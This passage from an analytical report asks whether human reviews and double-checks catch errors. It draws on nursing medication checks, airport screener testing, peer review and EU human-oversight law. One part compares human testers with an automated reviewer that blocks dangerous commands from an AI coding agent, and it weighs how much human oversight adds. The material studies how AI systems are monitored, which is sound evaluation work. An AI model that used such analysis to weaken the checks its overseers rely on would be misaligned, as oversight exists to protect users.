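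Independent checks might do better than the primed ones nurses usually make. Westbrook describes a randomized simulation that tested this by having 82 nurses give medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with a second nurse who checked independently. The last column shows what two equally good nurses would catch if their misses were unrelated.

| Nurses' experience | One nurse caught | Two nurses caught | Two would catch if misses were unrelated |
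|---|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |

Double-checking came from engineering, where designers add a spare part in case the first one fails. Experienced nurses came close to checking independently, as two separate parts would. For less experienced nurses, the second check made no significant difference. Westbrook attributes this to *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort when other people share a task.

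Westbrook also says that nurses were 10% less likely to catch errors when working in pairs, and uses this to argue against mandatory double-checks. But the figure must refer to each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone. A better argument against the practice is that the nurses overwhelmingly thought independent checks were impractical on a busy ward.

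A Michigan children's hospital stopped requiring a second nurse to check high-risk medicines in its pediatric intensive care unit. Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Independent Double Checks in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, examined 37,968 doses of these medicines over 40 months, before and after the change. Reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. Checking took 1.9 minutes with one nurse and 9.7 with two. However, the error count depends on reporting, and a second nurse might notice and report a mistake that the first missed. Removing that nurse could therefore hide some errors as well as let others through.

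In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a recent survey, Italian units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked all drugs. This difference may not be evidence for checking everything. If double-checking caused it, units with no double-check should have done worst, but they were not clearly worse than units that checked everything. Units may instead have introduced the targeted check after a run of errors, or the units that use it may be more willing to report errors.

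An experienced second nurse who checks independently probably catches errors, but hospitals rarely get that kind of check. Britain's National Health Service spends an estimated £412 million to £1.28 billion a year on double-checking, according to the ISRCTN (2026) entry for a study that runs until 2028. The study will try to reduce double-checking on wards in three hospital trusts, but only to prepare for a full randomized trial.

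### A manager's sums

Fear of blame can make a manager keep a check that loses money. Suppose a company reviews a million items a year at $2 each, and the reviewers catch one error per 10,000 items that no other check would find. If each catch saves $5,000, the review costs $2 million a year and saves $500,000. A manager who ended it would receive 1% of the net saving as a bonus, or $15,000. But the manager would also take on a 5% risk of losing $500,000 in future earnings if a missed error caused a scandal, which is an expected loss of $25,000.

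| If the review ends | Company | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $2,000,000 in review costs | $15,000 bonus |
| Expected loss | $500,000 from 100 missed items | $25,000 (5% of $500,000) |
| Net result | $1,500,000 gain | $10,000 loss |

The manager keeps the review, which is better for the manager but worse for the company than ending it. Ending it would benefit the manager if the risk of the personal loss fell below 3%.

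The example assumes that nobody blames the manager when a bad item gets past the reviewers. If keeping the review carried a 3% risk of the same $500,000 loss, ending it would add only two percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $10,000, and the manager would take the bonus. The explanation therefore holds only if people blame a manager more for removing a check than for keeping one that fails.

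There is little direct evidence that organizations keep checks that find nothing. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four classic experiments on people's preference for an existing arrangement and found strong support for that preference in three. But the scenarios didn't involve removing a check or risking a career, and people who simply prefer what they already have would keep a useless check even if they didn't fear blame.

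Patients and staff told University of Hertfordshire researchers, who plan to reduce double-checking, that nurses' anxiety about making errors could be a big obstacle. That anxiety may be easier to change than it sounds. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland report in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) that 58% of nurses at the Michigan unit favored single-checking before they heard the evidence, and 91% did afterward.

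### Proof that somebody checked

Rules can also keep a check in place, because an auditor can see whether someone did it much more easily than whether it worked. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* that studies often count a documented second check as compliance, whether or not the second nurse checked independently or carefully. In Michigan, software locked the first nurse's screen until a second nurse signed, and finding that second nurse took an average of 7.5 minutes. The signature showed that the second nurse had come to the screen, but not that they had examined the dose. Contracts kept card signatures in use in much the same way.

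External rules only partly explain why organizations keep these checks. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) reports that regulation in England requires double-checks only for intravenous drugs and medicines that need complex calculations. But double-checking is widespread there. Many hospitals must therefore require it where regulators don't.

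Organizations may keep checks that find nothing in order to look responsible. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt practices that outsiders associate with good management, whether or not the practices help with the work. They added that organizations avoid examining these practices too closely, in order to protect that appearance. Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often examine an organization's system of controls instead of the work itself, so the organization learns to produce controls that an auditor can inspect.

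The Australian hospital's policy called for independent checks, but 99% of the time its nurses did something else, which fits this theory well. However, Zhao and colleagues found more ordinary obstacles to proper checking, including interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse nearby. Many staff also believe in the practice. One person interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* called it "a safeguard for patients". A hospital that believes in double-checks will have much the same policy as one that only wants to look careful, so a better test would be whether hospitals keep the policy after their own staff have stopped believing in it.

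A third possibility is that checks accumulate because organizations find them easier to add than to remove. According to a position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, Rae and colleagues (2018) used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that are done in the name of safety but don't make work safer. Researchers who studied construction found that companies responded to serious accidents with blanket requirements that also covered work without the same risk. Companies kept other requirements out of habit after the work had changed. One safety coordinator described a policy as "generic and outdated" but "still there" (AIHS, *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, 2026).

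Organizations also tend to ask for more evidence to remove a check than to add one. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, published by myosh, which sells safety software, quotes researchers who found that none of the organizations they studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, though removing one was harder. That would produce clutter even if every manager acted in good faith. But it is hard to tell which checks are clutter. A builder who fills in the same form every day for ten years can say that it wastes time, but would be unlikely to know if it had prevented a fatal fall. It also makes sense to ask for more evidence before removing a check if a wrong removal can kill someone and a wrong addition takes an hour a week.

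### Overlooking removal

People may keep a check because they don't think of removing it. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments in which people often missed improvements that involved removing something unless the task reminded them of that option. The researchers also looked at suggestions sent to a new university president, and only 11% involved removing something, according to Slashdot's *Adding Is Favored Over Subtracting In Problem Solving*. Tor (2021), in *Why Our Brains Miss Opportunities to Improve through Subtraction*, reports that the researchers think this habit may help explain why red tape proliferates. The 11% would be stronger evidence if we knew how many of the university's problems could be solved well by removing something.

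Later experiments support the effect but suggest that it varies. A 2022 replication recorded in FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* collected 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) reported mixed results from two of the original tasks, and found that Swedish adults were more inclined to remove things than American adults. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed a general preference for adding, which was weaker when removing something took less work. Ending a review takes far less work than improving it, so the effect may be modest for reviews.

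The Michigan hospital's history seems to fit only partly with the idea that people keep checks because they don't think of removing them. In five years, the hospital ran at least four projects to make nurses follow the double-check rule before anyone asked whether the rule was a good idea. But one of those projects had already shortened the list of medicines that needed two nurses, so the staff had thought of removing something. The idea also can't explain why a check survives after someone has publicly proposed ending it, as Westbrook has.

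### Unseen costs and missing results

An organization has less reason to end a check when the burden falls on other people, such as visitors who have to solve a website's image puzzles. Some double-checks make patients wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics. But the hospital pays for the nurses' time, and A$4.5 million a year is a large sum for a single hospital. It may still overlook the expense because the nurses are already on duty, so ending the check wouldn't reduce the wage bill, and the budget doesn't show what other work they could have done.

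Hospitals also seldom know what their double-checks catch. In 2025, British researchers set out to observe which errors double-checks identify and which occur despite them, according to the Health Research Authority's *SaSI-MEDs*. By then, nurses had been double-checking medicines for about sixty years. Because nobody has these figures yet, critics have no data to counter a supporter who cites a memorable catch.

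Better figures might not be enough to change how hospitals double-check medicines. Westbrook cites reviews from 2012 and 2020 that found little or no reliable evidence of benefit, and says that many hospitals now require double-checks for more medicines than before. Hospital managers may be ignoring the research, or they may accept ISMP's argument that weak studies are a poor reason to abandon a safeguard.

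### Good reasons to keep a check

Deterrence could make the review worth its cost. If catches are its only benefit, the review loses the company $1.5 million a year. At $5,000 per bad item, it would break even if it also deterred 300 bad items a year, or three for each one it catches. If it deterred 400, its total benefit would be $2.5 million a year, and the manager's caution would have been right for the company too, because ending the review would cost it $500,000 a year.

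Expecting a check can also make people less careful. Konwinski and colleagues worried that the first nurse was more likely to make a mistake *because* a second nurse would check the dose. If people made all 100 of the mistakes the company catches each year because they relied on the review, ending it would lose nothing and save the full $2 million.

Whether a second checker deters wrongdoing more than they make colleagues careless probably depends on what the check is for. A tired nurse has a reason to relax when someone else will also check the dose. But a second nurse who watches a colleague handle morphine may discourage theft, even if they never catch a wrong dose. The Michigan study measured reported medication errors, deaths, days in the hospital, nurses' opinions and nurses' time, so it could have missed a reduction in theft.

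Reviewers can also serve as a backup if an earlier step fails. If the company's automatic filter breaks down once in ten years, the reviewers would have to catch 3,000 extra bad items during the breakdown to make up for ten years of losses. They might catch that many if the filter normally stops thousands of frauds a day. But they would have to recognize bad items as soon as they arrived, after years of seeing almost none, and the research on rare errors and fading skills makes that doubtful.

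An emergency is a fair test of a check kept as insurance, because people are hurried and more likely to make mistakes. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors in ordering or preparing medicines that reached the patient even though nurses did a double-check first. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong and failed to notice the error.

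Some evidence supports keeping checks as training. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to choose an optional double-check, so they may have found it useful or at least reassuring. Nobody seems to have measured whether they learned from it. Seniority can also make a check less effective. ISMP mentions a simulation in which some experienced nurses talked less experienced ones out of acting on an error they had correctly suspected. A hospital that wants to train new nurses could have an experienced colleague work beside them for a few months, instead of requiring double-checks throughout their careers.

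Wanting a named person to answer for each decision is a better reason to have someone review software's decisions than to have a second nurse check the first nurse's work. The first nurse is already responsible, and when both nurses sign, each can assume that the other checked properly. Zhao and colleagues list this shifting of responsibility among the risks of double-checking.

Finally, people should be careful about removing what they don't understand. In 1929, the essayist G. K. Chesterton wrote about a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton thought the reformer should first find out why somebody had built it. The Michigan team did roughly that when it traced double-checking to an engineering theory about machines and found nothing in the theory to suggest that it should apply to people.

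Hospitals have also changed since the 1960s. Westbrook points out that they now have barcode scanning, electronic medication records and nurses with much more formal education. Under Chesterton's rule, a hospital could never drop a useless check if nobody had recorded the reason for it. Such a hospital could instead try working without the check on one ward and see what happens.

### Checks that organizations dropped

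The Michigan hospital's double-check, signatures on card payments, and Claude Code's default permission prompts all ended after another safeguard had taken over much of the same job. At the hospital, pharmacists prepared some of the medicines and nurses scanned barcodes. Payment cards had chips, and Claude Code had an automated reviewer. The organizations that ended these checks had also set the requirements themselves, so they didn't have to persuade a regulator or a customer to change them.

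None of these organizations ended the check everywhere. The Michigan unit left chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition out of its pilot because staffing and procedures differed, not because of the danger. Visa kept signatures for cards without chips, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes.

These features can't be enough on their own, since many hospitals have barcode scanners and write their own policies but still require two nurses. The Michigan hospital also had an unusual investigation. After a medication error in 2019, it asked a team that included nurses, pharmacists, safety specialists and nursing leaders to find ways to strengthen the double-check. The team concluded instead that the unit should try working without it. A manager who ends a check on the advice of such a group, and can cite published research, probably faces much less personal risk than one who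 decides alone.

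## How can an organization measure whether its reviewers still add anything?

The Michigan hospital learned how it would manage without a double-check by going without one. Most organizations rely on figures that their software already records, such as how often reviewers approve items, how often they overrule a machine and how long they take. These figures don't show how many errors the reviewers catch. To find that out, an organization has to plant errors, have two checkers judge the same items, recheck some decisions, or stop reviewing part of the work and see what happens.

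### Approval rates, override rates and time per item

A high approval rate, like the Utah judges' 98%, can mean that nearly all the items are good or that reviewers are missing bad ones. Frequent overrides of an AI system are not a reliable sign of vigilance either, because worse reviewers can overrule it more often than better ones. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people with a bonus and feedback were better than people without them at telling the chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose both groups supervised an AI that was wrong only 2% of the time, and overruled right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. The better group would overrule 8.5% of the AI's answers and the worse group 12.6%, because nearly all the answers would be right and the worse group overrules right answers more often.

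Time per item is slightly more useful, because a very short time can show that no proper review took place. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, the average review time at Cigna. But a longer time doesn't show that the reviewer found anything. The freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers ended up no more accurate than GPT-4.

### How many errors to plant

A planted-error test is the most direct way to measure the hit rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the organization plants good items as well as bad ones, it can also measure the false alarm rate, the share of good items that reviewers wrongly flag. It can then use the two rates to calculate the reviewers' sensitivity (how well they tell bad items from good ones) and criterion (how readily they flag an item).

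Even a small test with planted errors can show that a review step has stopped working. A reviewer who catches a fraction h of errors will miss all n planted errors with probability (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when h is about 3/n. So if reviewers catch none of 30 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that they catch less than about 10% of errors. If they catch none of 300, the limit is about 1%.

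Catching nothing in ordinary work is much weaker evidence. The same formula applies, but it limits only the yield, which is the base rate (the share of items that are bad) times the hit rate. If a reviewer finds no bad items among 10,000, the yield is probably below 0.03%. If 1% of the items are bad, the hit rate is then probably below 3%. If only one in 10,000 is bad, the result is little evidence about the hit rate, because even a perfect reviewer would find nothing in 37% of such batches.

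It takes more errors to measure a hit rate precisely. To come within a margin e of the true rate with 95% confidence, an organization has to plant about

n = 1.96² × h(1 − h) ÷ e²

errors. For a hit rate near 15% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 196. For a hit rate near 50%, it is 384. The formula treats each planted error as a separate trial, but one reviewer may be much better than another. An organization that wants to know about a whole team should therefore spread the errors across many people.

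The organization also has to spread the planted errors over time. If they make up 1% of the queue, planting 196 of them requires a queue of 19,600 items. Planting them more densely would finish the test sooner, but people find a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the reviewers would do better on the test than in their normal work. Even at 1%, the test may overstate how well they find errors that normally turn up once in 10,000 items.

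### Fake guns in real luggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners throughout the day with software called threat image projection, which adds a stored x-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the x-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. When a screener suspects a banned item and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether it had planted one. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

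In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these planted images, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck.

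| Reliability | Planted images needed per screener, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 481 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. The average screener saw 345 images in six months, which would usually be enough to reach 0.8 but not 0.9. Measuring screeners reliably also took more images as scores rose. By the last six months, most screeners were so close to a perfect score that a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images each, more than any of them saw.

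The airport also ran 1,184 undercover tests in which people tried to carry real banned items past the x-ray. Screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding the real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images, so the planted images measured something relevant. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

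The rising scores are also hard to interpret. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the fake images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues also couldn't calculate a false alarm rate, because the software recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, many of them for things like oversized liquids.

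Some planted images are easy to recognize as fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from the screeners' own airport. The screeners found visible flaws or an implausible scene in 34% of them. A planted item might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, which is an implausible place to hide it. These problems affected 65% of the fakes planted among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those planted in bags, so planting fakes only in bags would remove most of the problems.

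Unrealistic fakes inflate scores, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that they may also lead screeners to look for signs of fakery instead of weapons. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has only ever seen planted weapons may spot a real one, learn that the software didn't plant it, and conclude that the bag is safe. Occasional tests with real objects help prevent this by teaching screeners that a weapon the software didn't plant may still be in the bag.

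### Undercover tests

An undercover test puts a real object through the whole process. The best-known results come from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers in the United States. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas et al., 2015) reported that investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. If the attempts were typical, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 1% to 12%. In 2017 the failure rate was around 80%, according to an ABC News source quoted in International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. That might be an improvement, but it is hard to tell without knowing how many attempts there were or how difficult they were.

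The American detection rate of 4% is far below the European airport's 79%, but the two tests measured different things. Buser and colleagues counted only items that had to go through the x-ray. Roth, then the Homeland Security inspector general, told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* (2016) that the failures his office had found came from both technology and human error. The office's 2015 tests covered body-scanner software as well as screeners. If a scanner fails to mark a hidden object, retraining the person who reads its display won't help much. Roth also said the exact results were secret, so the public figures come from leaks.

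The hit rate also depends heavily on how difficult the tests are. At the European airport, after adjusting for item type and other factors, the odds of finding the item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. Whoever chooses the planted errors can therefore produce almost any hit rate. A sensible choice is to copy errors that previously got through, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and to report results for rare but disastrous errors separately.

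Staff can also give a test away. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* reports that in 2015 a contractor repeated the tests that TSA staff ran at their own airports, and screeners did worse when the contractor ran them. The TSA partly blamed local staff's difficulty in keeping tests secret. According to an earlier GAO report, the TSA concluded that one of its two testing programs had probably overstated screeners' performance. When GAO's auditors watched the redesigned local tests, they saw a test coordinator standing at the checkpoint at one airport. At another, a screener told them that officers often recognized a test because staff always used the same bag.

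The TSA's inspection office avoids most of these problems. It picks airports at random and limits how soon a tester can return to one. Its teams test several checkpoints at once and then leave, because word of a test spreads quickly. The office also discards results from officers it has already tested with the same item. It sets the rules for this before the test begins so that nobody can drop inconvenient data afterward.

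Another TSA office ran the larger program of routine tests and chose its scenarios mainly by professional judgment. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 kinds of attack through PreCheck, its faster lane for passengers it considers low-risk. Only one of the 30 scenarios the office tested in 2017 used that lane, so even a precise hit rate for the other 29 would not measure how well screeners catch attacks through PreCheck.

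### Two checks on the same items

A high hit rate doesn't show that reviewers catch anything other checks would miss. To count the errors that only its reviewers catch, an organization can use *blind parallel review*, in which two checkers judge the same items without seeing each other's decisions, and then compare the results. Anthropic's trial allows this comparison because its testers and auto mode judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

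| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone blocked 89.0% of the commands. Adding a person would raise that to 89.6%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. That gain rests on only six catches, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 1.2 points. People's hit rate was 13.6%, more than 20 times the share of commands that only they caught.

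People caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the software missed were evidently harder for people to catch too. An organization that multiplied people's overall catch rate by the number of commands the software missed would have expected people to catch about 16 of them, but they caught six.

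In ordinary work, nobody knows how many bad items there were to begin with. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Applied to two checks, this *capture-recapture* method gives

total bad items = (caught by people × caught by software) ÷ caught by both

For these commands, the estimated total is 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or 978, which is only 7% below the true total of 1,053. The estimate is much less accurate for the commands that got past both checks. People and software together caught 943, so the estimate implies that 35 escaped, but the actual number was 110.

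The method assumes that the two checks catch errors independently. Here they tended to catch the same ones, which made the overlap larger and the estimated total smaller. Checks that specialize in different errors produce an estimate that is too high. When both checks probably catch the same easy errors, it is safest to treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

### Who was right?

If the items contain no planted errors, someone has to decide which checker was right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals.

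About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in any human review. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of people, so a second AI tended to add less that was new than a second person. AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, although their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Counting unmatched points without checking them would have treated both kinds of reviewers' mistakes as contributions. The study couldn't count flaws that nobody raised.

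Parallel review alone measures only agreement. Kim and colleagues describe how NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee accepted a quarter of submissions, this was better than chance, because a committee choosing at random would have rejected three-quarters of the papers that the other accepted. But the experiments can't show which committee chose the better papers.

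Other conference data suggest that people can add a lot to an AI's judgment. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR, another AI conference, that had received both human reviews and reviews that detection software classified as AI-written. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the average scores predicted which papers the conference accepted. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half.

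| Papers with at least | Human scores | AI scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review of each kind (8,015 papers) | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| Two reviews of each kind (1,850 papers) | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Combining human and AI scores predicted acceptance better than either kind alone. Unlike in the Claude Code trial, people contributed much that the AI did not. Part of the advantage probably comes from averaging more reviews, which reduces the effect of any one reviewer's whims. The gap between human and AI scores was much smaller for papers with at least two reviews of each kind.

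A bigger problem is that the reviews influenced the decisions. If a committee follows its human reviewers, their scores will predict acceptance even when their judgments are poor. The AI-written reviews were official reviews too, so they may have had the same effect. The result shows that human scores help predict what the conference will accept, but not necessarily which papers are sound. A better test would compare the scores with something the reviewers couldn't affect, such as whether other researchers later reproduced the papers' results.

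### Rechecking approved and rejected items

An organization can also estimate a hit rate without planting anything. In a *random audit*, someone with more time or better information rechecks a random sample of the items that reviewers approved. The number of bad items in the sample shows roughly how many the reviewers missed.

Suppose reviewers correctly flag 300 bad items and approve 99,000 others. Auditors check 2,000 of the approved items and find four bad ones, or 0.2%. That suggests about 198 misses in all and a hit rate of 300 ÷ 498, or 60%. Because the audit found only four misses, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 54 misses to 507, so the hit rate could be from 37% to 85%. Choosing more of the 2,000 from items that look risky, and weighting the results to allow for that, would narrow the range without enlarging the audit.

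An audit fails if the auditors miss the same errors as the reviewers. Auditors may also defer to a decision they can see, as the Greek teachers stayed close to a suggested grade. Hiding the original decision and mixing in some rejected items should reduce that deference. An audit of only approved items can't show how many good items the reviewers rejected.

An organization can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by releasing a random sample of rejected items and waiting to see how many turn out to be bad. Consider the online merchant whose reviewers declined 180 of every 1,000 orders and approved ten frauds. Over 20,000 orders, they would decline 3,600 and let 200 frauds through. The merchant could release 5% of the declined orders, or 180. If 40 of those turned out to be fraudulent, the reviewers had probably stopped about 800 of 1,000 frauds, a hit rate of 80%, with a 95%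 confidence interval of roughly 74% to 84%.

This test may cost less than it seems. At the costs Amarasinghe and colleagues used, letting 40 frauds through would cost the merchant 120 times the average order value. But the test would also save 140 good orders, worth 112 times that value, so the net cost would be about the value of eight average orders.

Random release works only where mistakes come to light and do limited harm. It suits card fraud better than money laundering, which may never be discovered, and no platform could justify releasing images of child abuse to test its moderators. If a later check exists, the organization can instead record the reviewer's flag, let the item continue to that check, and then stop it before it does damage. This would show whether the later check catches the item too.

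### Removing the review at random

None of these tests measures deterrence, because people still expect a review while the tests run and behave accordingly. To measure it, an organization has to remove the review from a randomly chosen part of its work and tell the people affected. If they don't know the review is gone, they will stay as careful or honest as before, and the trial will measure only the errors that reviewers would have caught.

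The organization would choose units that can work separately, such as branches, wards or customers, and draw lots to decide which lose the review. After giving people time to adjust, it would count the harm in both groups in a way that doesn't depend on the reviewers. The Michigan hospital's count of reported errors depended partly on its reviewers. The hospital also compared one unit before and after the change, so anything else that changed over those 40 months could have affected the result.

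A removal trial can detect strong deterrence but may miss a small loss of catches. For example, the company that reviews a million items a year and makes 100 unique catches might stop reviewing half of its items for a year. About 500 bad items get through in the half it still reviews. If the reviewers only catch errors, 50 more will get through in the other half. If they also deter 400 errors a year across all items, 200 of those will get through as well, for a difference of 250. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 60 in either direction, so the company would notice a difference of 250 but probably not one of 50. Four years of data would reveal both, if nothing else changed. The company would need still more data if errors were concentrated in some branches.

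Nobody could responsibly run this trial on airport checkpoints, because attacks are so rare that both groups would probably record none, and a single one could be catastrophic. The long absence of another September 11 doesn't show how much the checkpoints contribute either. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (2026), Rahmanan quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who gives most of the credit to reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who fight back. Those safeguards and the checkpoints have protected the same flights, so we can't separate their effects using the safety record. Roth argued in 2016 that the checkpoint had no easy substitute, because intelligence agencies had usually not identified attackers in advance. That is a good argument for checking every passenger somehow, but it doesn't show that the existing check works.

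### Keep, redesign, sample or end

A review is worth its cost if

base rate × share uniquely caught × loss per bad item + value of deterrence > cost per review

where each value is per item reviewed and the cost includes the harm from false alarms. The share uniquely caught is the proportion of bad items that only the reviewer stops. The formula shows why unique catches matter so much. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each permission prompt takes ten cents' worth of a developer's time. With no other safeguard, people who performed like Anthropic's testers would catch one dangerous command per 74,000 prompts, at a cost of about $7,400. With auto mode also running, they would make one unique catch per 1.8 million prompts, at a cost of about $175,000. That might be worth paying to protect a bank's main database, but not a student's homework.

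The tests point to different decisions.

| What the evidence shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Unique catches and deterrence are worth more than the review costs | Keep the review and continue planting errors |
| Reviewers miss costly errors that they could catch with more time, better information or a different task | Redesign the review and test it again |
| The review pays for risky items but not for the rest | Review the risky items and a random sample of the others |
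| Even an optimistic estimate of its benefits is below its cost | End the review in stages, at random where possible |

An organization that redesigns a review can start by asking people only what the AI can't tell it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, derive a rule for this. In its simplest form, the value of asking a person about one aspect of a case is

β² × Var(H<sub>⊥</sub>)

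where H<sub>⊥</sub> is the part of the person's judgment that the AI's output can't predict, Var is how much that part varies from case to case, and β is how strongly it predicts the outcome. An AI that always scores a paper's clarity one point too high doesn't need a person's help, because software can subtract the point. An AI that gives every paper nearly the same score for clarity may need it.

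Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 conference papers. Human judgments on three well-chosen aspects, combined with the AI's scores, predicted the papers' overall scores almost as well as human judgments on all ten. An AI model extracted those judgments from existing human reviews, so the test doesn't show how well reviewers would do if asked about only three aspects. But it suggests that a narrower review can preserve most of what people add.

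For sampling, the organization needs to know which items are risky enough to justify a review. Ignoring deterrence, the break-even base rate is

cost per review ÷ (share uniquely caught × loss per bad item)

If a review costs $2, a missed error costs $5,000 and reviewers catch 20% of bad items that no other check would catch, a review pays for itself only where more than one item in 500 is bad. Reviewing only a random sample of the safer items would let most of their errors through, but it would help show whether the risk had changed. It might also preserve some deterrence, since people wouldn't know which items would be reviewed.

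Before ending a review, an organization should judge it by the top of the confidence interval for the review's benefits. If reviewers catch none of 30 planted errors, their hit rate could still be almost 10%, which may be enough to justify the cost where one miss could kill someone. The organization also has to compare the review with other uses of the money. GAO (2017) concluded that the TSA lacked the analysis it needed to balance costs, effectiveness and risk across its security measures.

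Tests with planted errors become less trustworthy once people's jobs depend on the results. European rules require extra training for screeners whose scores on planted images fall too low, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on those scores. This gives reviewers a reason to learn what the fakes look like and managers a reason to choose easy ones. An organization can reduce both temptations by having outsiders choose and plant the errors, replacing errors that nearly everyone catches, and using the results to judge the review process rather than individual reviewers.

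## What do legal requirements for human oversight of AI achieve?

Laws on human oversight of AI generally require that a person be able to overrule the system. The main European laws and the American state laws discussed here don't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require tests with planted errors. An organization can therefore comply without knowing whether its reviewers catch anything. The laws are more useful to people who want to challenge a decision, and some make it harder for a company to pass off an automated decision as a human one.

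### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public services. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

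If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Nurses at the Australian hospital hardly ever did this kind of independent double-check. EU or national law can exempt police, border and immigration authorities, which are likely to be among the main users of these systems.

None of this applies yet. The Act's last provisions were due to take effect by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use when the rules take effect have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those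 meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring system for years without having to meet Article 14.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. This right, in Article 22, has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. Read literally, the article doesn't apply if a person has any part in the decision, so regulators added a test. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that under European guidance, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

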